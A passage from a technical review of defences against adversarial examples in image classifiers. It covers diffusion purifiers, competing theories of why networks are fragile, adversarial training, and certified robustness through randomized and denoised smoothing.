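CR = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where g is the purifier with its draws fixed. A smaller ratio means stronger compression.

To see how much protection compression provides, they attacked the purifier with the same fixed draws that it would use in the test. More noise gave stronger compression and higher accuracy:

| Noise steps, out of 1,000 | Average compression rate | Accuracy at 8/255, draws known |
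|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

A rate of 0.231 shrinks a change of 8/255 to the equivalent of about 1.8/255, which an ordinary classifier can withstand on some images. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the classifier could withstand on each purified image, and combined this with the compression rate to predict the accuracy of three purifiers. They predicted 26.0, 40.9 and 10.6 per cent, and the accuracies under PGD attack were 23.7, 34.9 and 10.9 per cent. Because the predictions required no attack on the purifiers, they are fairly strong evidence that compression explains the protection that remains without randomness.

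A simple model shows why a diffusion model compresses some changes more than others. If images follow a normal distribution, a step of size h towards more probable images multiplies a deviation by

1 − h/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of natural images in that direction. With h = 0.1, the step halves a deviation where σ² is 0.2, but removes only 1 per cent of it where σ² is 10. Directions in which natural images hardly vary lead off the manifold, so the purifier suppresses changes there and leaves changes along the manifold almost intact. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, which may be why the smooth perturbations of Kassis and colleagues survive purification.

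When the attacker did not know the draws, the same purifier with 100 noise steps scored 71.9 per cent under PGD, or 59.3 per cent when the attack averaged over the draws. Liu and Wei attribute the whole difference from 23.7 per cent to gradient masking. They found that perturbations aimed at two different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given set of draws to only 0.17. They also found that the classifier alone usually gives the correct label until a perturbation points closely enough in the adversarial direction, and then the label changes abruptly. A perturbation aimed at the wrong draws will therefore often fail.

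But calling all of this masking goes too far. Effective perturbations exist for each set of random draws, but an attacker who can't know the draws needs one perturbation that works for most of them, and there may not be one. The true accuracy against that attacker probably lies between the accuracy when the draws are known and the lowest accuracy that attacks have achieved so far without knowing them. For the purifier that Liu and colleagues used, that range is about 17 to 41 per cent, with the upper figure coming from their strongest test. Researchers could narrow the range by finding attacks that work better on average across draws, or by proving a limit on what any single perturbation can achieve.

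### What is left of the claim of restoration

These measurements show that a diffusion purifier generates a new image, with details that depend mostly on chance, rather than recovering the original. Purification did bring the attacked images as a group closer to the distribution of clean ones, but Liu and Wei found that purifiers that left a smaller distance between the two groups were not consistently more robust. The new image also usually keeps the original's class, since clean accuracy in their tests was about 86 per cent. A purifier can therefore help a classifier without restoring the original pixels, as long as it preserves the class.

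The manifold argument is also partly right. Diffusion models suppress changes that lead off the manifold, which gives real but limited protection. They can't be expected to remove a change along the manifold, towards another plausible picture. Such adversarial examples exist, as the failure of a perfect Defense-GAN showed in 2018.

### More noise

If stronger noise gives stronger compression, a designer might add more of it and find another way to preserve the class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, try this by keeping the purified image x̂ within a ring around the incoming image x:

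κ_min ≤ d(x̂, x) ≤ κ_max,

where d is a measure of distance. An attacked image lies close to a boundary between classes, so a result too near to it may still fall in the wrong class, whereas one too far away may have lost the original content. The lower limit abandons the idea that a purifier should stay as close as possible to its input, which had served GDMP badly.

NADD reached 44.23 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best purifier. It takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds, because it needs only 29 denoising steps. With so few steps, an attacker can also compute exact gradients.

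The accuracy figure may still be too high, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, and DiffPure's AutoAttack results on ImageNet were about as high before Du and colleagues retested it. Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they conjecture that noise helps by deceiving attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model, which would be a form of masking. Running PGD with exact gradients and many draws, then purifying the finished images afresh, would show how much of the gain is real.

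### Weaknesses that purifiers share

Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not protect a classifier, because attacks made against one purifier can also work against other defences. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one diffusion purifier and submitted the resulting images to eight other defences, with the same classifier behind each. The attacker had no access to those eight and used only PGD, averaged over random draws. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labelled correctly beforehand.

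The average includes JPEG compression and two simple filters as well as diffusion purifiers, so it doesn't show how well the strongest of the eight did. The shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. To look for a common cause, Wang and colleagues mapped each defence's sensitivity to adversarial changes, using a method that also works for filters without gradients. They report that defences in the same family have similar sensitivities. If so, choosing at random among existing purifiers would add little protection.

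## What the proposed causes imply for filters

A theory of why classifiers are fragile should also predict which filters can help. Non-robust features are one proposed cause. Others are the way small effects add up across pixels, the position of the boundaries between classes, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and the way networks store features.

### Many small changes that add up

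Goodfellow and colleagues based FGSM on a theory of why networks are fragile. Over short distances, they argued, a network responds almost linearly to its input, so the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose that each colour value has a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 in a linear score, and that an attacker may change each value by 8/255:

| Colour values in the image | Shift from changing one value | Typical shift from changing all at random | Shift from changing all in the direction of their weights |
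|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.0006 | 0.035 | 1.9 |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels) | 0.0006 | 0.24 | 94 |

If two classes differ slightly in every pixel, the gap between their scores grows with the number of pixels, as does the effect of an attack, so a larger image is not necessarily more fragile. The attacker has the advantage when the classifier puts much of its weight on values that hardly differ between the classes. Linearity does not explain why training would produce such weights.

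The main evidence for the theory is that FGSM, which takes a single linear step, works at all. In the ImageNet experiments of Guo and colleagues, it fooled an undefended network on 80 to 90 per cent of images. Salvatore and colleagues object that the theory does not easily explain why PGD, which takes many smaller steps, works better. The objection matters most for robust networks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, for example, was about ten percentage points less accurate under PGD than under FGSM.

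The theory that linearity causes adversarial examples helps to explain why the filters it inspired failed. Rounding breaks the linear response into jumps, but the jumps average out over many values. With rounding to eight levels, as in the earlier example, an attack of 8 steps on 3,072 evenly spread values still causes an average change of 8 steps, give or take about 0.3, so a classifier that adds the values up with similar weights receives almost the whole attack. BPDA, an attack that follows this average slope, removed all the protection of thermometer encoding, which was designed to counter linearity.

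### Boundaries close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise their account, the boundary between two classes tilts so that it passes close to the images along directions in which the images hardly vary.

Take images with only two values. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier that goes by the sign of x₁ + k·x₂ labels every image correctly, whatever k is. The distance from each image to the boundary, however, is

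1/√(1 + k²),

which is 1 when k = 0 and about 0.1 when k = 10. In the second case an attacker need only change x₂ by slightly more than 0.1. Ordinary training has little reason to correct the tilt, because no training image reveals it.

This theory is the most favourable to filters. A filter that sets x₂ to 0 restores the full distance to the boundary without reducing accuracy. The argument for purification is based on much the same idea.

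But a direction in which images vary little can still carry evidence about the label. In the earlier example with two measurements, deleting the one that varied less lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. Photographs seem closer to this case. The highest frequencies account for little of the variation between photographs, yet Yin and colleagues' networks exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNet using only those frequencies. Salvatore and colleagues also cite work by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples on the manifold. A filter that removed every change leading off the manifold would not remove these examples.

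### Distances in high-dimensional space

Another theory holds that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples, because of a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Treat each image as a point in a cube with one dimension per colour value, and take any region that fills at least half of the cube. The share of the cube that lies farther than ε from that region, in ℓ2 distance, is at most

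e^(−πε²).

At ε = 1 the share is at most 4.3 per cent, however many dimensions the cube has. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by 4.6/255 in a CIFAR-10 image and by only 0.66/255 in a 224 by 224 photograph.

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) turned this into a theorem about classifiers. It appears in corrected form in a study of input dimension by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to class i, then an image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

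1 − Uᵢ · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Uᵢ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It is small if the class's images are spread widely and huge if they are crowded into a small part of the cube.

If Uᵢ were small, the theorem would rule out any fixed filter as a defence, because it holds for every way of dividing the cube into classes, including f∘g. It would only partly apply to a random filter, which divides the cube differently for each image, so a perturbation that works for one division may fail for the next.

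But real images do crowd together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied three collections of images, two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all the images. They wrote this volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With classes this compact, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the attacker's mean squared change exceeds λ/π. Even for λ = 0.80, the attacker would have to change each colour value by about half its range, which is enough to turn every picture grey. The attacks in their experiments typically needed a mean squared change of between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

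The volumes are rough estimates. The classes had too few images to fill a box in thousands of dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. But the estimate of λ would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 for the theorem to imply anything about such small attacks.

Pal and colleagues (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is compact in this sense, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. The same conditions would allow a perfect filter, one that replaces each image with a standard example of the nearest class. To choose that class, however, the filter would have to classify the image itself. Geometry therefore doesn't rule out a good filter, but it gives no reason to think that building one is easier than building a robust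 classifier.

### Experiments with larger images

With the theorem out of action, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the effect of dimension directly. They shrank the images in all three collections to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across and trained separate networks for each collection and size, 192 in all. The networks used four designs, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression or a learned denoiser. The researchers then looked for the smallest change that fooled each network on 90 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly. These are the figures for ResNet-50 on photographs of food, converted from mean squared change to typical steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale:

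| Defence | 64 by 64 pixels | 400 by 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| denoiser | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| adversarial training | 4.53 | 1.92 |

Larger images needed smaller changes per value under every defence, but the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from 0.41 to 0.91 for the undefended network. If a fixed total length were enough at every size, as the simplest versions of both the linear and the concentration theories suggest, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.2 instead of the observed 2.8. On another task, in which the undefended network had to identify the generator that made each image, the change per value fell by a factor of about 11. The change needed therefore depends on both the dimension and the kind of evidence that the label depends on. The generator task depends on faint traces, which a larger image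 may preserve in more detail.

An adversarially trained network was the most robust in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and image size. The filters usually helped a little, though in the table JPEG slightly weakened the network at 400 pixels. Since the paper doesn't state whether the attacks passed through the filters, even these small gains may be overstated. But for one design, a frozen image encoder with a small trainable network on top, the denoiser improved robustness on the food photographs considerably more than adversarial training did, perhaps because adversarial training could adjust only the small network.

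A targeted attack, which must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, was only moderately harder than an attack that could produce any wrong label. At 400 pixels, the targeted attack's mean squared change on the most robust networks was 2.3 to 3.9 times as large.

Some fragility may exist before a network learns anything. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that networks with random weights already have adversarial examples. For a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives the whole image, the theorem gives a 95 per cent chance that an image of 3,072 values has an adversarial example within about 20 per cent of its vector length. For an image of 150,528 values, the distance falls to 3 per cent. For convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the bound becomes small only if each position in the image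 holds many values, and a colour photograph has three. The theorem therefore has little bearing on real image classifiers, but it shows that a network can be fragile without having learned any non-robust features. A filter that removed only such features might leave a weakness behind.

### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold:

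{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. If the "cat" set fills most of the cube, every picture of a dog or a truck should lie close to some image that the network calls a cat.

To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

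d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

d is 3,072 if all 3,072 variances are equal, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network d was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the samples vary in many dimensions. It gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. The gap was as wide in larger models. An ordinary ImageNet network accepted images that varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

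To connect dimension with distance, they model the accepted set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is

(D − d)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(d/6) − R } )²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the first term. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions and about 50 for one that had them all. (For the radii they used, the formula itself gives only about 11 in the second case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so neglects its short axes.)

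The model predicts the trend correctly but does not explain adversarial examples at the standard budget. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can move the input at most about 1.7.

### The test on 18 networks

The theory predicts that more robust networks should accept sets that have lower dimension and lie farther from a random point. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to reduce the dimension, and both predictions held. The participation ratio, which measures dimension, fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from noise to the accepted set rose from almost zero to about 600. For some classes with the lowest dimensions, such as a "deer" set with a ratio of 80, the sampled images looked like the animal.

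Still, the relation was loose in places. One network had a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, but its ratios ranged from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", so a network can gain much robustness with little reduction in dimension. The networks also differed in many other ways, so an experiment that changed only the dimension of the accepted set would be much stronger evidence that dimension is the cause.

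The sampling method adds doubts of its own:

- The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If it stops early, the samples keep the variation of the noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. This confirms that the network accepts images close to noise in every direction, but it says little about the rest of the set.
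- Robust networks are less confident. They typically give 60 to 70 per cent to the right class on photographs they label correctly, so the 0.9 threshold excludes most real photographs. Part of the fall in dimension may come from this stricter demand.
- The neighbour-based figures kept rising as the researchers added samples, so they are lower bounds.
- The search failed for two combinations of network and class, and the researchers left out networks with gradient masking. Their results therefore don't cover most of the filters that designers have proposed.

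Salvatore and colleagues go further and conclude that a network cannot become robust until the dimension of its accepted sets falls to the human level, but this is false as a general law. A classifier that calls an image "light" when its average brightness exceeds one half accepts half of the cube, so its accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions. Yet on pictures that are nearly black or nearly white, it withstands changes of almost half the range in every pixel. Robustness depends on whether the accepted set comes close to real pictures of other classes, which a high dimension makes likely but does not guarantee. They checked that distances from natural images followed distances from noise, which supports their conclusion for the networks they studied.

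### Removing directions from the image

Many filters work by deleting directions. A strong blur deletes fine detail, for example, and an ideal version of such a filter is a linear projection P, which keeps some directions exactly and sets the others to zero. The defended classifier accepts x when the original classifier accepts Px, so its accepted set is

{ x : p(c | Px) > 0.9 }.

Any part of an attack along the deleted directions now has no effect. Along the directions that P keeps, the classifier accepts exactly what it accepted before. If the filter leaves a clean picture x unchanged, then for every perturbation δ within the kept directions

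f(P(x + δ)) = f(x + δ),

and each of those attacks works as well as it did without the filter.

How much the filter helps then depends on where the classifier was fragile. Here are two classifiers with three inputs each. Both output "cat" when the score exceeds 1, the clean image is (0, 0, 0), and the filter deletes the third input:

| Score | Budget needed, no filter | Budget needed, with filter |
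|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₃ | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ | 0.143 | 0.167 |

The filter makes the first classifier six times as hard to attack and hardly changes the second. Like a tilted boundary, the first classifier is weak mainly in one direction, which the filter can remove. An image network resembles the second classifier if its accepted sets spread almost evenly over all directions.

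Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the accepted images with those of natural images and found that they matched hardly better than chance, even for the most robust networks. This suggests that the weakness isn't confined to directions in which natural images vary little. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attacks also suggest this, since they lay mostly in directions that a blur would keep.

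A projection also can't lower the dimension of the accepted set. If it keeps 1,000 of 3,072 directions, the defended classifier ignores the other 2,072 and so accepts any variation along them. This is the right behaviour when the variation carries no evidence about the label, which is another sign that dimension alone is a poor measure of robustness.

Nonlinear filters could do more. A purifier might turn an unrecognisable image that the network classifies as a cat into one that it doesn't, and so shrink the accepted set in the directions that lead to unrecognisable images. One could test this by sampling the purifier and classifier together, computing gradients through both and averaging them over the purifier's random draws. The theory would gain support if purifiers that withstand stronger attacks also accepted fewer unrecognisable images.

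### Features that share neurons

The remaining theory concerns the inside of the network. In a layer with n neurons, a network can give at most n features perpendicular directions of their own. With superposition it stores more, and their directions overlap. If a feature with direction fᵢ has activation aᵢ, it also produces a false activation of

aᵢ · ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

in every feature j whose direction overlaps with its own. This is usually harmless, because an ordinary image activates few features and the network learns to ignore small false activations. An attacker can activate many at once. If a feature overlaps with 40 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker activates each of those by only 0.05, the false activations add up to 0.2. This is the linear theory again, with features in place of pixels.

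Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small models that Elhage and colleagues had designed in 2022. Each model receives 100 features, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct all 100:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the model stores in its 20 units, so the experimenters could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. An attack is a change to the input, of up to 10 per cent of the average input's length, that makes the reconstruction worse.

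Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models with different amounts of superposition. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for one dip where models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Superposition was varied by changing how rare the features were, which also changed the test data. They argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, since models with fewer active features ought to be harder to attack.

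They then reversed the experiment by training new models partly on attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per unit than ordinary models, and their features overlapped about half as much on average. They withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter as well as the total.

They could test only this second direction on a real image network, ResNet-18. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to each of several versions of the network that had undergone different strengths of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, which should be harder when features overlap heavily. The reconstruction was more accurate for more robust versions. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reply that untested confounds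 limit what this measure can show about the number of features and their interference. For instance, adversarial training might simplify a layer's activity in some way unrelated to overlap.

In the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, PGD images 351, and FGSM images only 128. The PGD figure fits the theory well. The FGSM figure is harder to interpret, because FGSM also fools ordinary ImageNet networks most of the time, and it seems to do so here without activating many extra features at that stage.

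*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 values, so some overlap is unavoidable in networks like this one. The same argument doesn't work for CIFAR-10. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has ample room to keep the ten classes apart in its last layer, and its robust accuracy is still about zero. Superposition could explain that only through overlaps among other features, earlier in the network. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, widening the layer did remove the adversarial examples, but that doesn't settle the matter, because photographs contain far more features than anyone has counted.

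If superposition causes adversarial examples, a filter on the image leaves the overlaps between features in place. It can help only by limiting how many features an attacker can activate at once, and even a fraction of them may be enough. A filter between the layers could delete the weak activations that the attack would rely on.

### Whether the neurons are cleaner than the theory assumes

In the autumn of 2026, several studies questioned how much superposition real networks contain. The most relevant to image classifiers is Cammarata's informal October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find the original examples of superposition in the image network InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), but now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for them. The network's last layer had seemed full of neurons that mixed unrelated things. After ordinary improvements to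 the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

This is evidence against applying the toy models to image networks, because a toy model with too few units does pack unrelated features together. It also suggests attacking both Cammarata's improved network and the original with ordinary PGD as a direct test. Their neurons differ greatly in how mixed they look, so if that mixing were the main cause of adversarial examples, the improved network should be much harder to attack.

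The essay's better-known figure, that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, comes from a language model and counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's study is also about language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Neither result is direct evidence about image classifiers.

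A more basic reason neither result refutes the superposition theory is that both describe what neurons do on ordinary inputs. Cammarata also notes that the figure depends on how far one counts weak activations. A neuron may respond mainly to one pattern and still respond slightly to many others. An attacker chooses an unusual input and can use thousands of these weak effects, which cancel or stay below a threshold on ordinary inputs.

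The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, shows that such effects are easy to miss on ordinary inputs. Lewis, who had proposed the superposition theory with Gorton, was a co-author. Deleting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss on ordinary text by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

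Deleting weak activations is not enough to remove the effects of superposition, even if superposition is an important cause of adversarial examples and the network hardly needs those activations. The k-winners-take-all defence deletes them in image networks, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated it almost completely. An attacker can also push activations over the threshold, or push the right ones below it.

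### What changing the classifier achieves

Most of these theories suggest changing the classifier so that its weights depend less on values that barely differ between classes, its boundaries lie farther from the data, it accepts smaller sets of inputs, or its features overlap less. Adversarial training does not directly target any of these changes, but it measurably produces the last two.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench is 75.28 per cent, for perturbations of up to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network reached 45.8 per cent under a weaker test, and DiffPure in front of an ordinary classifier reaches roughly 40 to 47 per cent.

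Much of the recent progress comes from more data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, in a simple model with normally distributed classes, learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an ordinary one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues report that leading methods on RobustBench now train on extra images generated by diffusion models. Some also penalize differences between the network's predictions on a clean image and its attacked copy. So diffusion models, which also serve as purifiers, have been more useful for generating training images. Used that way, they change what the classifier learns and add no computation when it runs.

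Models still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under adversarial perturbations that people barely notice, even though the task has only ten classes.

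## Whether noise and denoising can give a proof of robustness

Researchers could test the filters and purifiers described so far only by attacking them, and a better attack could always lower the measured robustness. Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the label. Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest length that a given majority can guarantee.

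### The certified radius

Let z be noise drawn separately for every colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier S returns the most probable answer of f on noisy copies:

S(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + z) = c ).

If the top class has probability pA and the runner-up has pB, then S(x + δ) = S(x) for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below

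R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The certificate still helps when the defender receives an image that has already been attacked. If the perturbation was smaller than the radius certified for that image, S must give the clean original the same label.

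### Why the attack and the classifier don't matter

Adding δ to an image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much.

To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible classifier. Suppose it must give class A to 90 per cent of the original cloud. It can give the wrong label to the other 10 per cent, and it does most damage by placing those errors where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its vote for A falls to

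Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a value back into a probability. In the example above:

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible vote for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 24% |

The calculation uses no gradients and covers every perturbation of a given length, including those nobody has thought of. It holds for any function f, even a random one. It can't be improved without more information about f, because f might be the worst case.

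As with DiffPure, only the noise along the direction of the perturbation δ hides it. So although noise with σ = 0.25 has a total length of about 97 for a 224 by 224 colour image, it can certify robustness only against much shorter perturbations.

### Which weaknesses a vote can remove

Smoothing removes small pockets of error. Suppose the input is a single number and f outputs "dog" for everything below 1, except between 0.10 and 0.12, where it outputs "cat". At x = 0, an attacker can change the label with a change of only 0.10. With σ = 0.5, about 96 per cent of the noisy copies are still labelled "dog", which certifies the vote against changes of up to 0.88.

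Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier gives back the same classifier, so a flat boundary that lies close to the data stays where it is. This also explains why, in the earlier one-number model of Gao and colleagues, a majority vote removed everything the random filter had gained.

For large images, Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy copies, because an ordinary network has not been trained on such images. That training can itself reduce fragility. In the earlier example with two measurements, training the classifier with noise of σ = 0.5 lowers the weight of the fragile measurement from ten times the other's weight to about half of it. Clean accuracy falls from 92.1 to 85.2 per cent and robust accuracy rises from 44.4 to 77.4 per cent, with or without a vote. So when the network has been trained on noise, some of the protection may come from a change in the classifier,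 and the result is only weak evidence about whether a filter alone can work.

### The number of samples

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a value that pA exceeds with 99.9 per cent confidence. They then set pB to 1 − pA. The whole procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

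Producing a label without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system returned no label for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1 per cent. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the winner of the ideal vote, but may be able to make the vote close enough that the system often returns no label.

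The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy receives the same label, the certified radius is at most about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the image harder to classify.

### Putting a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied the method to classifiers that had never been trained on noise. With σ = 0.25, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled only 12 per cent of ImageNet images correctly by vote, and they could certify 4 per cent at a radius of 0.5. They put a denoiser g in front of it, so that the vote became

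S(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(g(x + z)) = c ).

The certified share rose to 33 per cent, and the weights of f stayed the same. The theorem still applies because f∘g is just another function.

This denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution is known exactly, whereas the earlier denoisers had to remove a perturbation that the attacker had chosen to be hard to remove. Salman and colleagues trained it partly to match the clean image and partly to make f give the same label it gave the clean image. When they trained it on substitute networks, without access to the weights of f, they still certified 31 per cent. They used this version to protect four commercial image services.

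Diffusion models are better denoisers, and they already exist. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained neither. The diffusion model expects the same mixture of image and noise as in DiffPure, where √ᾱ is the share of its contrast that the image keeps. To match it, the defender chooses the time step at which

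σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ,

multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ and runs the denoising network once.

Denoising in one step worked better than the usual long sequence of random steps. The single step gave a blurred but mostly faithful picture, whereas the full sequence added sharp details that sometimes belonged to another class. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. With noise of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained only at that level gave 60.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.3 per cent for an ordinary diffusion model, which is trained on many levels.

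Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, went back to several steps but dealt with the invented details by a second vote. They denoised each noisy copy 40 times, with ten steps each time, and took the most common label. Without this vote, extra steps lowered certified accuracy, and with it they raised accuracy. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each system labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius, using the best noise level for each radius:

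| System | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | unchanged | 33% | 14% | not given | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues | unchanged | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | unchanged | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

Some of the progress comes from better classifiers rather than better denoising, since the last two systems use a much stronger classifier, trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0 per cent with such a classifier and 55.7 per cent with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The gain from the second vote is also smaller than it appears in the table, because the one-step method scored above its published figures when Xiao and colleagues reran it on ImageNet, reaching 74.0 per cent at 0.5 and 59.8 per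 cent at 1.0.

The second vote needs 400 runs of the denoising network for each noisy copy. A certificate based on 10,000 copies, the number that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet, would therefore take four million runs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this amount of computation as a limitation and report that ten repetitions of two steps still give useful certificates.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

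Much recent work tries to make smoothing more flexible or reduce the computation it needs. A defender normally has to choose one noise level for all images. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion denoiser with σ = 0.25 certified 57.0 per cent at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, while σ = 1.0 certified 32.2 per cent at 0.5 and 19.3 per cent at 1.0. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, trained a second network to choose the noise level for each image. Since an attacker might try to change that choice, they smoothed the second network as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so within it neither the noise level nor the label can change.

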